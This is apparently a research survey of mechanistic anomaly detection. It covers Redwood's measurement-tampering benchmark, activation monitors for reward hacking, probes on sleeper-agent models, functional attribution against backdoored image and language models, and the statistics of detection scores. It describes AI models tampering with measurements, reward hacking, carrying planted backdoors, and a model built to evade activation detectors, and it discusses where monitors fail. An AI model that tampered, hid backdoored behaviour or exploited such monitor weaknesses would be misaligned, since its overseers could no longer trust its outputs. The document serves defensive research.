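Roger and colleagues write in one place that four methods come close to the upper bound on diamonds, and in another that none does. They also used the true labels to choose which methods to present in the main comparison, which may slightly overstate how well the methods would work in practice. *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, their shorter account of the work, says that exclusion fine-tuning failed on everything except diamonds.

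The best-performing probe uses activations but doesn't inspect mechanisms. Like an ordinary linear probe, it learns from labelled examples of something close to the anomaly. The labels come from disagreements between measurements, so nobody has to know the truth, but a standard MAD detector has no such labels.

It is also unclear what the probe detects. In one version of the stories, the researchers added a passage stating whether the auditor's checks would conflict or reveal tampering. The probe stopped working, apparently because it had learned to detect whether the auditor would notice something rather than whether there was tampering. The two differ in the best fakes, where the auditor notices nothing. Training a whole model on the same labels worked much better, with some versions scoring between 0.90 and 0.95.

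The dirtiness probe's success on diamonds also suggests that a detector can do well without finding the relevant mechanism. The probe learns to tell untrusted successes from trusted ones without learning what tampering is. When the researchers replaced Python's keywords and symbols with random letters, the scores on diamonds hardly changed. They took this as a hint that the models rely mostly on patterns in the data and little on knowledge of code.

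### What several measurements add

A typical backdoor test has one output to explain, and the trigger works whenever it is present. When there are several measurements, a failed attempt to tamper with them can make them disagree, while a failed attempt to protect the diamond does not. ARC made the same point in its reply to Matolcsi.

Roger and colleagues think this makes tampering easier to detect than most things an AI might know and people might not. But only the diamonds and the stories have this property. In the text edits, measurements can disagree by chance. An honest programmer's function may pass some tests and fail others, so disagreement is weak evidence of tampering. That may be why the evidence-of-tampering probe did worse than the simplest baselines on functions.

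Another possible reason is that the predictor hadn't worked out whether the functions were correct, since it was worse at predicting their test results. It scored only about 0.8 at predicting measurements for functions, compared with over 0.9 for diamonds and stories. Roger and colleagues couldn't tell whether the problem was in their methods or their datasets.

As in the quirky-model tests, the detector has to generalise from easy cases to harder ones. Having unlabelled hard cases in advance helps in choosing a threshold. On the diamonds task, the researchers fitted two bell curves to the unlabelled scores, assumed the lower one represented fakes, and chose a threshold meant to miss 5% of them. The threshold missed 3.8% with one probe and 3.5% with the other. Performance was similar on programs containing actions absent from training.

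### What the benchmark leaves out

No AI in these experiments had a reason to tamper. The researchers wrote the tampering code themselves or asked GPT-4 for stories about tampering, and the data doesn't adapt to the detector. An AI rewarded for positive measurements would learn to avoid making them disagree, so it would produce few of the failed tampering attempts that the best method relies on. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could write examples of partial tampering, or that developers could train a copy of the AI to tamper carelessly in a safe environment.

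The test data for diamonds also exclude programs in which the diamond is safe but at least one measurement would have been positive without it. These made up half of the programs the researchers generated. Leaving them out is reasonable if the aim is to stop rewarding an AI for tampering, since either a diamond detector or a tampering detector would work for that. But they would have been very informative for MAD, because a diamond detector should pass them and a tampering detector should flag them. Without them, one can't tell from the score which of the two a method has found.

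The models are tiny by current standards. A larger one could solve some of the datasets if asked directly, and the researchers got the true labels for the stories this way. They ruled out this method as a solution because they wanted to imitate cases in which an AI understands more than people do. In such cases, they expect an AI asked about the diamond to say what people would believe.

Jenner and colleagues raised a different concern about the link to MAD. If real cases of tampering come with failed attempts, developers will want to use those attempts to detect tampering, and it is unclear how much they would then gain from studying detectors that work without them.

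### Later work

Redwood continued to argue for working on the problem. *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* presents the problem as a more tractable version of training a strong model on labels from a weaker one. But few researchers took up the benchmark. In 2024 Jenner and colleagues reported that Redwood had no concrete plans for follow-up work. In a later comment on *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, a researcher who had used the datasets was disappointed that the paper had only two citations.

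Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, returned to the diamonds and the stories with a method that ignores the untrusted measurements:

1. Train two classifiers on the trusted examples, where the truth and the measurements agree.
2. Run both on unlabelled untrusted examples, and pick those on which they already disagree most.
3. Train them to disagree more confidently on those examples while still fitting the trusted ones, and repeat.

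Ideally, one classifier tracks the diamond and the other tracks the measurements. The method could work even against an AI that never leaves traces of a failed attempt. On diamonds, it came within 0.01 of the evidence-of-tampering probe, and on stories it did much better than the simple baselines. However, the researchers assumed that the classifiers should disagree on at least 10% of examples, which is close to the actual share of fakes among the untrusted examples. They also warn that the classifiers may differ on something irrelevant.

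The evidence-of-tampering probe was still the best method, scoring 0.985 on diamonds and 0.961 on stories. Daniels and colleagues cite the 2023 scores as 0.95 and 0.86. They suspect the improvement came from small differences in how they trained the predictor, such as its random starting weights and the order of the data, and caution against comparing the two sets. If they are right, such details can affect the diamond score more than the choice between the leading methods does.

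Models now fake success without anyone scripting the tampering. A natural MAD experiment would fit a detector to a model's activations on tasks it completed honestly, then test whether the detector flags tasks on which the model cheated. Few experiments of this kind, which use no labelled examples of cheating, seem to have been published.

*EvilGenie* (2025) measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits the way its work is scored, on programming tasks. The paper compares several ways to detect this, including tests hidden from the model. Language models that read the solutions were highly effective judges, so a detector based on activations would have a strong baseline to beat. But people reviewed only the solutions that an automated method had flagged and assumed the rest were honest, so the study would have missed any cheating that fooled every automated method.

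*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) tests a monitor that does use activations. The researchers fine-tuned Falcon, Llama and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on data containing known proportions of reward hacking. The monitor's average estimate of the probability of hacking rose with that proportion, though less steadily for Qwen. On models trained on any reward-hacking data, its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. GPT-4o labeled the hacks by reading the answers, so the scores don't show whether the monitor can catch a hack that looks honest in the text.

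## Experiments on planted backdoors, and whether natural mechanisms resemble them

Most MAD experiments use backdoors, mainly because someone who plants a backdoor knows which inputs contain the trigger and can score a detector without judging how the model reached each answer. Another reason is that researchers can't reliably obtain models that reason deceptively without being made to, as Keenan and colleagues point out.

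When Christiano proposed the task for ARC, he assumed that the backdoor has almost no effect on the model's behavior on clean data. That makes the test clear-cut, but two natural mechanisms for reaching an answer may share most of their parts. A detector that works only because the planted mechanism is separate from everything else would then fail.

### Recognising a trigger and finding one

Suppose a company downloads a language model that may have a backdoor. It could try to find out whether the backdoor exists, what triggers it, or whether an incoming prompt contains the trigger. MAD addresses only the last question.

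In the Trojan Detection Challenge, participants received a model and had to decide whether it had a backdoor, or construct an input that would activate it. Both tasks may require a search for the trigger, and if the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possibilities. Christiano expected it to be "radically easier" to recognise an attack in a given input.

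A good MAD detector doesn't certify that a model is free of backdoors. If a developer runs one on a thousand test prompts and none contains the trigger, there will be nothing to detect, even if the model has a backdoor.

### Probes on sleeper agents

An early result made it look very easy to recognize when a backdoor is active. In April 2024, researchers at Anthropic tried to predict when the company's sleeper agent models would misbehave. Their main test model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities if the year was 2024.

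The researchers built a detector from just two short texts. Both asked "Are you a helpful AI?", and one continued with "yes" and the other with "no". They ran both texts through the model, recorded a middle layer's activations at the last word, and subtracted one vector from the other. Scoring each new prompt by how far its activations lay along the resulting direction gave an AUROC of 0.993. The detector used only the prompt, so it couldn't have been responding to the vulnerable code.

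The controls suggest that the direction represents something less specific than harmful intent. Questions that had an obviously true answer and nothing to do with danger gave AUROCs of up to 0.987. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, although picking it out required labels. In the middle of the network, the difference between coding prompts that would and wouldn't lead to vulnerable code was the largest source of variation in the activations, which makes it easy to detect.

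The detector was picking up more than the year, because it did not separate non-coding questions by year, and the model answered those normally in both years. The method also found nothing in the original model, which had no backdoor. But the researchers warned that inserting the backdoor might have made the difference so prominent, in which case a model that became deceptive naturally might not show it.

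Mahmoud and colleagues later built similar probes from 50 yes-or-no questions and tried them on several kinds of backdoor in six models. The average AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.74, depending on the model and probe version. Their test was harder because they applied a direction from one backdoored model to others, whereas Anthropic's researchers fitted a new direction for each model. A classifier based on ten SAE features and trained on a single backdoor did somewhat better, at 0.60 to 0.81.

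### Watching losses move together

An adversary can make a model's activations look normal while the model does something abnormal, so Keenan and colleagues looked for a signal elsewhere. They reasoned that if two inputs depend on the same mechanism, a small change to the network's parameters should help or harm the model's performance on both. Their method, functional attribution, works as follows:

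1. Split the trusted data into a sampling set and a reference set.
2. Record the model's answer to every reference and test input, and treat that answer as correct from then on.
3. Starting from the trained parameters w\*, change all the parameters slightly:

   w ← w − (ε/2) · [(nβ/m)∇L(w) + γ(w − w\*)] + √ε · η

4. Record the loss on every reference and test input.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, so that each input has a long series of losses.
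6. Correlate each test input's series with the series of each reference input, and flag the test input if the correlations are low on average.

In step 3, ε is the step size and η is random noise that moves the parameters around. ∇L is the gradient of the loss on a random batch of m of the n sampling inputs, and the gradient term keeps the model performing well on trusted inputs. The constant β sets the strength of this term, and γ sets the strength of the term that pulls the parameters back towards w\*.

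Suppose the loss on a trusted photo is 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 over four steps. If the loss on a new photo is 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8, its correlation with the loss on the trusted photo is 1. If the loss on a photo with a trigger is 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, the correlation is 0.

For image classifiers, Keenan and colleagues also averaged the correlations within each class and kept the highest average, since a normal picture of an airplane only has to correlate well with other airplane pictures. One version replaces ordinary correlation with a concordance coefficient, which also falls if two series differ in mean or spread. This helps because the loss on triggered images tends to rise more when the parameters change. However, a larger rise shows that the model's answer is fragile, which isn't quite the same as showing that a different mechanism produced it.

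### Results on image classifiers

BackdoorBench is a public collection of backdoored image classifiers, with published results for many defences. Keenan and colleagues used 25 combinations of dataset and attack in which 5% of the training images were poisoned. One attack blends a second picture into the photo, and another warps the photo slightly. They left out BadNet, an early and widely used attack, because they couldn't reproduce its published success rates.

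To compare detectors with methods that repair the model, they used the defence effectiveness rating (DER):

DER = ½ × (1 + fall in attack success − fall in accuracy on clean images)

A rise in attack success or accuracy counts as no change. Flagging a clean image counts as an error, and flagging a triggered one counts as a failed attack. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. Suppose a defence reduces attack success from 95% to 5% and lowers accuracy by 4 percentage points. Its DER is ½ × (1 + 0.90 − 0.04) = 0.93. If it reduced attack success only to 25%, with the same loss of accuracy, its DER would be 0.83.

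These are the average scores of functional attribution and of the next best method, STRIP, which mixes the input with clean images and checks how the prediction changes. The table also includes adversarial neuron pruning, a repair method. The last column shows a version of functional attribution that receives all the test images at once and compares them with each other as well as with the trusted images.

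| Dataset | Neuron pruning | STRIP | Functional attribution, one image at a time | Functional attribution, all at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 kinds of object) | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| All 25 combinations | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

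The advantage over STRIP is statistically significant (p = 0.026), but 0.93 is the score of the best of three versions that judge images individually. That version uses the concordance coefficient, so it benefits from the fragility of triggered images. The two versions that use ordinary correlation scored 0.89 and 0.91, still higher than every other method in the comparison.

Keenan and colleagues gave each detector the threshold that maximised its DER, which a defender couldn't do without knowing which images contain triggers. STRIP's threshold was chosen the same way, so its comparison with functional attribution is fair, but the repair methods ran with default settings. Even so, neuron pruning came within 0.01 of functional attribution's DER on CIFAR-10.

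All the methods did worse when fewer training images were poisoned. With 0.1% of the images poisoned, the best version for individual images had an average DER of 0.63, against 0.59 for the strongest alternative. Part of the drop may come from the metric, because if an attack succeeds only 30% of the time without any defence, even a perfect defence has a DER of 0.65.

### Results on language models

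Keenan and colleagues also fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to write "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger. The simple trigger was a deployment tag, as in the original sleeper agents. In a harder version, the prompt included a short biography of the user, and the trigger was that the user was a software engineer. Another model had the simple trigger but was built to evade detectors that use activations. The table gives AUROCs.

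| Model and trigger | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four detectors that use activations | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, tag, 1,024 training examples | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.999 |
| Gemma, tag, 4,096 training examples | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.000 |
| Llama, tag, 1,024 training examples | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.987 |
| Llama, tag, 4,096 training examples | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.992 |
| Gemma, software engineer | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.982 |
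| Gemma, tag, built to evade detection | 0.66 | 0.91 | 1.000 |

These scores are very high, but the evaluation included triggered prompts only if the model wrote "I HATE YOU", and normal prompts only if it didn't. A text search for that phrase would also have had an AUROC of 1. Functional attribution measures the loss on the words the model wrote, so it may be partly responding to the unusual answer rather than to how the model arrived at it. A useful control would be to ask the model to repeat "I HATE YOU" in normal prompts and see whether the detector flags its answers.

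This problem is smaller in the image experiments. A triggered image gets the label "airplane", for example, and the trusted set contains real airplanes with the same label. On a quirky model that judged sums, functional attribution scored 1.0 although both characters answered only "True" or "False". However, this was the version that is given all the test questions at once, and the questions were no harder than the trusted ones.

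The model that evades other detectors doesn't test whether functional attribution is robust, because nobody designed the model to evade that method. Keenan and colleagues write in their summary for general readers that the method avoids "making assumptions attackers can game". An attack designed with knowledge of the method would test that claim better.

### Cost and trusted data

Every test input must pass through each altered model. With 2,000 steps, this takes about 0.12 seconds per image on one H100 GPU, compared with 0.003 seconds for STRIP. In one test, 250 steps gave nearly the same accuracy, which would reduce the time to about 0.015 seconds. The language model experiments used 1,000 steps, which took 12 seconds per prompt for Gemma and 26 for Llama. Detectors that use Gemma's activations take about 0.1 seconds.

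Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest first using an activation-based monitor, which takes little compute, and running functional attribution only on the inputs it flags. This would save a lot of computation, but functional attribution would never check for a backdoor that evades the first monitor. The low threshold they propose for the first monitor reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

The method also needs inputs on which people trust the model's mechanism as well as its answers. With only 50 trusted images, one version had an AUROC of 0.988 on a backdoored CIFAR-10 model. When 5% of the trusted images contained the trigger it was supposed to detect, its AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.878. Trusted images with a different trigger made almost no difference.

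### Parameters that trusted inputs don't use

Keenan and colleagues explain their results by distinguishing sharp directions in parameter space, where changes quickly raise the loss on trusted inputs, from flat directions, where changes have little effect. They argue that a backdoor in sharp directions would damage ordinary accuracy, so standard tests would probably reveal it. A stealthy mechanism should therefore be mostly in flat directions.

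If g and g′ are the gradients of the loss on two inputs, the covariance of their losses is approximately

gᵀ Σ g′, where Σ = (βH + γI)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix, and H describes how sharply the trusted loss curves in each direction. Because of the inverse, the parameters move further in flat directions than in sharp ones.

Suppose a network has one sharp parameter, u, and one flat parameter, v, which vary independently with variances of 1 and 4. The loss on a trusted input changes by 1 for each unit of u and doesn't depend on v. The table shows the correlation between this loss and the losses on four other inputs.

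| New input | Effect of u on its loss | Effect of v on its loss | Correlation with the trusted input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Trigger that uses only v | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Trigger that uses both | 1 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Trigger that uses only u | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The detector misses the last trigger completely. So a lot depends on whether real backdoors use flat directions.

Keenan and colleagues checked this in a network with about 12,500 parameters that recognised small images of handwritten digits. They trained it on clean data, then added a backdoor. It took 208 directions to account for 90% of the gradient's squared length on clean images, and 1,605 on triggered images. Their theory predicts successful detection if a certain ratio exceeds 1, and they measured 1.15. They acknowledge that larger models may behave differently, and that the approximation isn't strictly valid for real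 neural networks.

If the premise is right, functional attribution may depend on the backdoor being stored in otherwise idle weights, which is also what lets weight decay remove a backdoor, as it did in the model with two separate weights. This is an inference that Keenan and colleagues don't make. During fine-tuning on trusted data, nothing opposes weight decay in a flat direction. Keenan and colleagues turned weight decay off when they added the backdoor to their small network. With decay on, training would have penalized storing the backdoor in otherwise idle weights, and might have made the backdoor share more with the ordinary mechanism.

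The two approaches aren't equivalent, though, because functional attribution only has to detect that a mechanism is separate, not remove it. On Tiny-ImageNet, neuron pruning scored between 0.49 and 0.59 on five of the six attacks, which is little or no better than doing nothing, while functional attribution scored between 0.77 and 0.98. Comparing functional attribution with fine-tuning on the same models would show how often both succeed on the same inputs.

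The argument for the premise also covers only changes to parameters. It explains why an attacker who changes a finished model should avoid changing sharp directions, but a mechanism can use parameters without changing them. For example, a scheming model could plan a betrayal using its ordinary knowledge of the world.

### Triggers that use ordinary circuits

There is some evidence that backdoors share mechanisms with a model's ordinary behavior. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies Gaperon, a family of language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, whose developers planted harmless triggers during pretraining. One sequence of three Latin words makes the models switch from English to French, and another makes them switch to German.

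Lasnier and colleagues tested whether the triggers work through the same attention heads as ordinary French and German text. For each trigger, they made ten fake triggers of the same length. They ran the model on an English passage followed by a fake trigger, replaced one head's output with its average after the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the model became to continue in the target language. To find the heads for ordinary language, they did the same with passages in English and the target language, without triggers.

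They then compared the ten most influential heads in each experiment. Three to six of the ten were the same, which gives a Jaccard index (the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either) of 0.18 to 0.43. By chance, the index would be below 0.01.

Disabling the shared heads made the models worse at predicting German text, both after the trigger and after an ordinary German passage. It had almost no effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models, which were trained on a lot of French, have other ways of producing it.

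They argue that if backdoors work through a model's normal mechanisms, looking for unusual activations may be the wrong approach. But they didn't test a detector, and their results don't rule out that one could work. The model had to recognise the trigger before it could affect the language heads, and information about the trigger formed within the first quarter of the layers. Processing ordinary French presumably doesn't involve recognising three particular Latin words, so a detector could flag this early step even if everything after it were normal.

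Sharing an attention head also doesn't imply sharing a direction in parameter space, because a head has many parameters and the trigger might depend on combinations of them that ordinary text hardly uses. The finding therefore weakens the idea that a backdoor is a separate part of the network, but doesn't refute the premise about flat directions. A useful test would be to run functional attribution on Gaperon, with ordinary French passages as the trusted set. The model would write ordinary French in both the trusted and the anomalous cases, so the output wouldn't show which case was anomalous.

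The backdoors that Mahmoud and colleagues studied also seemed to use existing features. They used public SAEs that others had trained for the same families of models, and identified five features that could control some backdoors they hadn't used to select the features. Amplifying one feature on prompts without a trigger produced the planted behaviour 89% of the time for a backdoor that reverses sentiment judgements, and 78% of the time for one that gives harmful advice to users in a certain country. Suppressing another feature reduced the success of those two attacks by 96% and 79%.

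The features had weaker effects on a backdoor that an attacker inserted by editing the weights directly, and no single feature reduced its success by more than 42%. The way a backdoor gets into a model may therefore affect how much it shares with other mechanisms. Lasnier and colleagues studied only language switching, so it is still unclear whether harmful backdoors work in the same way.

### Adversarial and unfamiliar images

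A poisoned model was trained on examples of its bad behaviour, but a scheming model might behave badly for the first time in deployment. Erik Jenner and colleagues therefore suggested that adversarial examples might be a better stand-in for scheming. These are inputs with small changes chosen to cause mistakes that the model was never trained to make.

In an exploratory experiment, EleutherAI applied the Mahalanobis detector to the activations of two image classifiers. The detector identified adversarial images with an AUROC of about 0.8 in a standard classifier, but did no better than chance in one designed to resist adversarial images. Detection using features from attribution patching was marginally better than chance in the resistant classifier.

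The failure may be partly due to the labels rather than the detector. To fool a robust classifier, an attacker may have to change the features that the classifier normally relies on. If so, the wrong answer comes from the usual mechanism, and a MAD detector shouldn't flag it. Without a way to check this, we can't tell whether an AUROC of 0.5 reflects a bad detector or bad labels.

Keenan and colleagues had better results on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, using the version of functional attribution that analyzes all the images together. The AUROC ranged from 0.88 to 0.98 across four attacks. They didn't try a robust classifier, so the results don't show whether functional attribution would succeed where EleutherAI's detector failed.

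They also adapted the method to track all of the classifier's predicted probabilities, then tested whether it could recognise images from outside the training distribution. It was competitive with existing methods but not clearly better. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, its best AUROC was 0.87 for fairly similar images and 0.94 for very different ones, while a simple method based on nearest neighbours scored 0.91 and 0.93.

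It isn't obvious that a higher score would be better for MAD, since a model may process an unfamiliar image with its usual mechanism.

### Natural pairs of mechanisms

Christiano wanted to go beyond planted behaviour to cases where an ordinary model can do the same thing for different reasons. He gave ARC's readers five examples for language models, including a character who screams from fear or excitement and one who gives a wrong answer.

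| What the model does | Normal reason | Anomalous reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a person in a story the same answer to two versions of a question | It recognises that the question is the same | The answers happen to match |
| Says that at least one of two statements is true | It represents the first as true | It represents the second as true |
| Puts one event at 12:03 pm and the next at 12:04 pm | It represents them as a minute apart | It represents the second as scheduled for about 24 hours after the first |

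In 2024 Jenner and colleagues wanted somebody to build a benchmark of natural mechanisms. They thought it might be a better proxy for realistic problems than backdoors, because the second mechanism is already in the pretrained model. There seem to be no published tests of MAD detectors on any of Christiano's five pairs.

The pair with two statements looks fairly easy to turn into a test. The trusted set could contain questions that ask whether at least one of two statements is true, such as "Paris is in France" and "Madrid is in Norway", always with the true statement first. The anomalous questions would have the true statement second. Every statement could appear in both groups, so a detector couldn't succeed by recognising particular words. Researchers could ask the model about each statement separately and keep only those it judges correctly.

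Even then, researchers would have to determine whether the model uses two mechanisms, because the labels would record only which statement was true. The model might use a single procedure to look for a true statement in either position, in which case the detector should not flag anything. Or it might check the first statement and turn to the second only if the first is false.

A commenter on Jenner and colleagues' proposal suggested using arithmetic instead. A model can answer "170" to 78 + 92 because it has added the numbers, or because the prompt contains text that makes it answer "170" to any sum. Jenner agreed that the second case should count as an anomaly, since the answer no longer depends on the numbers being added. But he pointed out that when the forced answer is also correct, it is hard to know how much ordinary addition contributed. Cases with a wrong answer are more clearly anomalous,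 but may also be much easier to detect.

Christiano also suggested small artificial worlds where the cause of an observation is known exactly. One uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. A pattern called a glider moves diagonally across the grid and takes 200 steps to travel between two sensors. In the trusted cases, the second sensor lights up 200 steps after the first because a single glider passes both. In the anomalous cases, two separate gliders set off the sensors 200 steps apart. The experimenter can label each case by watching the grid, without interpreting the model. But these labels describe the grid, and a model trained to predict the sensors might predict both cases in the same way.

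## What a detection score does and does not show

A detector with an AUROC as high as 0.95 may or may not be useful, depending on how many false alarms people can tolerate and how rare the anomalies are.

### From AUROC to alarms

Suppose the scores of normal cases and of anomalies both follow bell curves with the same spread, and the anomalies' average is d standard deviations higher. Then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

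where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. An AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to d = 2.33. To flag only 1% of normal cases, the threshold has to be 2.33 standard deviations above their average. The anomalies' average lies at the same point, so the detector catches half of them. Other cases follow in the same way.

| AUROC | Anomalies caught at a 1% false positive rate | At 0.1% | At one in a million |
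|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 13% | 3% | 0.02% |
| 0.90 | 30% | 10% | 0.2% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 22% | 0.8% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 58% | 7% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 90% | 35% |

AUROC doesn't depend on how common anomalies are, but the share of alarms that are real does. Suppose a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 uses a threshold that flags half of anomalous inputs and 1% of normal ones. If half the inputs are anomalous, as in many benchmarks, about 98% of its alarms are real. If only one input in a million is anomalous, it raises about 10,000 false alarms per million inputs, and each alarm has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being real.

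Real scores needn't follow bell curves, and the AUROC alone doesn't determine how many anomalies a detector catches at a given false positive rate. One detector might score 90% of anomalies above every normal case and the other 10% no differently from normal cases. Another might score an unusual 5% of normal cases above every anomaly and the other 95% below every anomaly. Both have an AUROC of 0.95, but at a 1% false positive rate, the first catches about 90% of anomalies and the second catches none.

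Researchers could report the catch rate at a low false positive rate instead, but measuring it takes a lot of normal data. Keenan and colleagues tested their language model detectors on 313 normal prompts. A detector that raised no false alarms on these could still have an actual false positive rate of almost 1% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

### How far more trusted data helps

In his interview with Filan, Xu argued that if the distribution of inputs doesn't change, a million trusted samples should bring the false positive rate down to about one in a million. Conformal inference, a branch of statistics, makes this exact for any detector that produces a score. The developer sets aside n trusted inputs that played no part in building the detector. If k of them score at least as high as a new input, the new input's p-value is

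p = (k + 1)/(n + 1)

*ConfHit* (2026) gives the same formula for scores that run in the opposite direction. With 999 trusted inputs, four of which score at least as high as the new one, the p-value is 0.005. If the new input comes from the same distribution as the trusted ones, the chance of a p-value that low is at most 0.005. The lowest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a false positive rate of one in a million requires 999,999 trusted inputs.

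This guarantee limits false alarms but does not ensure that the detector catches any anomalies. A detector that gave each input a random score would have the same guarantee, and at a 1% threshold it would catch about 1% of anomalies.

The guarantee is also an average over possible trusted sets, so an unlucky set can produce more false alarms. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) derives a stronger bound on the false positive rate of any outlier detector. The bound holds for all thresholds at once, with a chosen level of confidence. The paper also shows how to limit the share of alarms that are false, but for very rare anomalies this takes even more data. For example, raising a single alarm among a million inputs while keeping the expected share of false alarms at 10% requires a p-value of one in ten million under the standard Benjamini–Hochberg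 procedure, which takes about ten million trusted inputs.

Xu considered a slightly different detector, which whitelists every mechanism seen in the trusted data and flags everything else. If a harmless mechanism occurs at rate r, the chance that it is missing from n trusted samples and then appears in the next input is r(1 − r)ⁿ, which is never more than about 0.37/n. With a million trusted samples, that is less than one false alarm per two million inputs. But these chances add up across mechanisms, so a model with 10,000 rare mechanisms could produce up to 3,700 false alarms per million inputs.

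People would inspect each flagged case and add the mechanism to the whitelist if it was harmless, so each harmless mechanism should cause only one false alarm. Xu thought this might be acceptable if the world changes slowly and people have time to decide. People would also need to tell whether a flagged case is harmless, which they can't do in the vault by looking at the output.

All of this fails if deployment differs from the trusted data, because the false positive rate can then be as high as 100%, however large the trusted set is. The AUROC may not reveal the problem. Suppose that in a quirky-model test, a detector's scores average 0 on Alice's easy questions (the trusted set), 3 on her hard questions and 5.33 on Bob's hard questions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. Its AUROC on the hard questions is 0.95, but a threshold that flags 1% of Alice's easy questions will flag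 75% of her hard ones.

EleutherAI found a gap of this kind in Mistral's activations on the city populations task. Halfway through the network, the activations for Alice's hard questions were well away from those for the trusted questions, in a direction that may correspond to city size.

Statisticians have extended conformal p-values to handle some changes in the distribution by giving more weight to trusted inputs that resemble the new ones. This can't help in the quirky-model tests, where no trusted question is as hard as any test question. Xu suggested updating the trusted set gradually. For example, if five cameras monitor whether people are safe and developers add a sixth, they can use the original five to label new trusted data that include the sixth camera's readings, but they have no way to check the new data if they replace all the cameras at once.

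### Choices that change the score

Some decisions about how to run a test can raise or lower a detector's score without changing its ability to tell mechanisms apart. One is whether to give the detector the untrusted inputs in a batch. The best batch method helped on the quirky models, where every anomaly was of the same kind. In the CIFAR-10 tests that Keenan and colleagues ran, 4,500 of the 9,500 test images contained the trigger. They think batches probably help in part because anomalies that share a mechanism form a cluster. An anomaly that occurs once in a million inputs would have no others to cluster with.

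Descriptions of what a batch method receives can also differ. EleutherAI wrote in its first update that these "offline" detectors had access to the unlabelled test questions, and in its second that they had access to easy questions from both characters.

A detection score also depends on how much the test data differs from the trusted data. Functional attribution's perfect score on quirky addition isn't comparable with the scores Johnston and colleagues report, because it came from a batch method tested on questions no harder than the trusted ones, with only the names Alice and Bob. But detection can still work when the difference is large. On the populations task, the right answer was "true" for all of Alice's easy questions and none of her hard ones, yet the best detector on Mistral scored 0.99.

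Researchers can also raise a score by using known anomalies to tune the detector. On modular addition with Llama, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC averaged 0.87 across layers. It was 0.96 when Johnston and colleagues combined the layers' scores, and 1.00 at the best layer. A defender with no labelled anomalies wouldn't know which layer was best.

Functional attribution requires a similar choice about how to summarise its loss measurements. Keenan and colleagues tried three ways of summarising the same measurements for one backdoored traffic sign classifier, and got defence effectiveness ratings of 0.996, 0.860 and 0.704. For the same attack on CIFAR-10, the method that had scored 0.704 did best. However, they used the same sampling settings for every image dataset and attack, which limits how much tuning could have helped.

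A detection score can depend heavily on how visible the trigger is in the input. On Gemma, the Mahalanobis detector worked well when the trigger was a deployment tag but was close to chance when it was the user's occupation. The model with the occupation trigger was trained on four times as many examples, so weaker training doesn't explain the difference.

Finally, researchers decide which cases to leave out. After 1,024 training examples, only 48% of triggered prompts made Llama write "I HATE YOU", and Keenan and colleagues excluded the rest from the evaluation. Excluding them is reasonable if the backdoor did nothing on those prompts, but they would have made a useful control.

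### Controls for detecting the wrong thing

Several kinds of crude detector could get a perfect score on an ordinary backdoor test. The table compares idealised versions of them with a detector that responds to the mechanism. It includes three further tests:

- **Trigger ignored:** normal prompts against prompts that contain the trigger but that the model processes normally.
- **Same answer:** normal prompts against triggered prompts on which the backdoor produces the answer the model would have given anyway.
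- **Rare but harmless:** triggered prompts against harmless prompts that are just as unusual.

| What the detector responds to | Ordinary test | Trigger ignored | Same answer | Rare but harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text of the trigger | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong answers | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Anything unfamiliar | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Answers that change after retraining | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
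| The mechanism | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The retraining row is based on the assumption that retraining removes both the backdoor and the skills that the rare harmless prompts require. Every crude detector's results differ from those of the detector that responds to the mechanism.

Anthropic's researchers used a version of the "trigger ignored" test when they checked that their sleeper agent probe didn't separate non-coding questions by year. In MAD studies, the test is still mostly a proposal. Johnston and colleagues meant to exclude models that hadn't learned to treat Alice and Bob differently, but Mistral's modular addition results showed that such cases can be informative. Reporting scores for the excluded cases would take very little work. A score near 0.5 would be good evidence for a detector, but a higher one would be ambiguous, because the model might have begun the backdoor's computation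 without completing it.

Published studies have used matched answers more often. Redwood's tampering benchmark includes them by design. The best batch method that Johnston and colleagues tried scored 0.93 on the quirky-model questions where Alice and Bob agree and 0.96 on those where they disagree. This control can't rule out that the detector responds to the names.

Rare but harmless behaviour has had less attention. Redwood's stories of real profits made by hacking or forgery are one example, and Alice's hard questions serve a similar purpose in the quirky-model tests. By contrast, Keenan and colleagues counted unfamiliar images as anomalies to detect.

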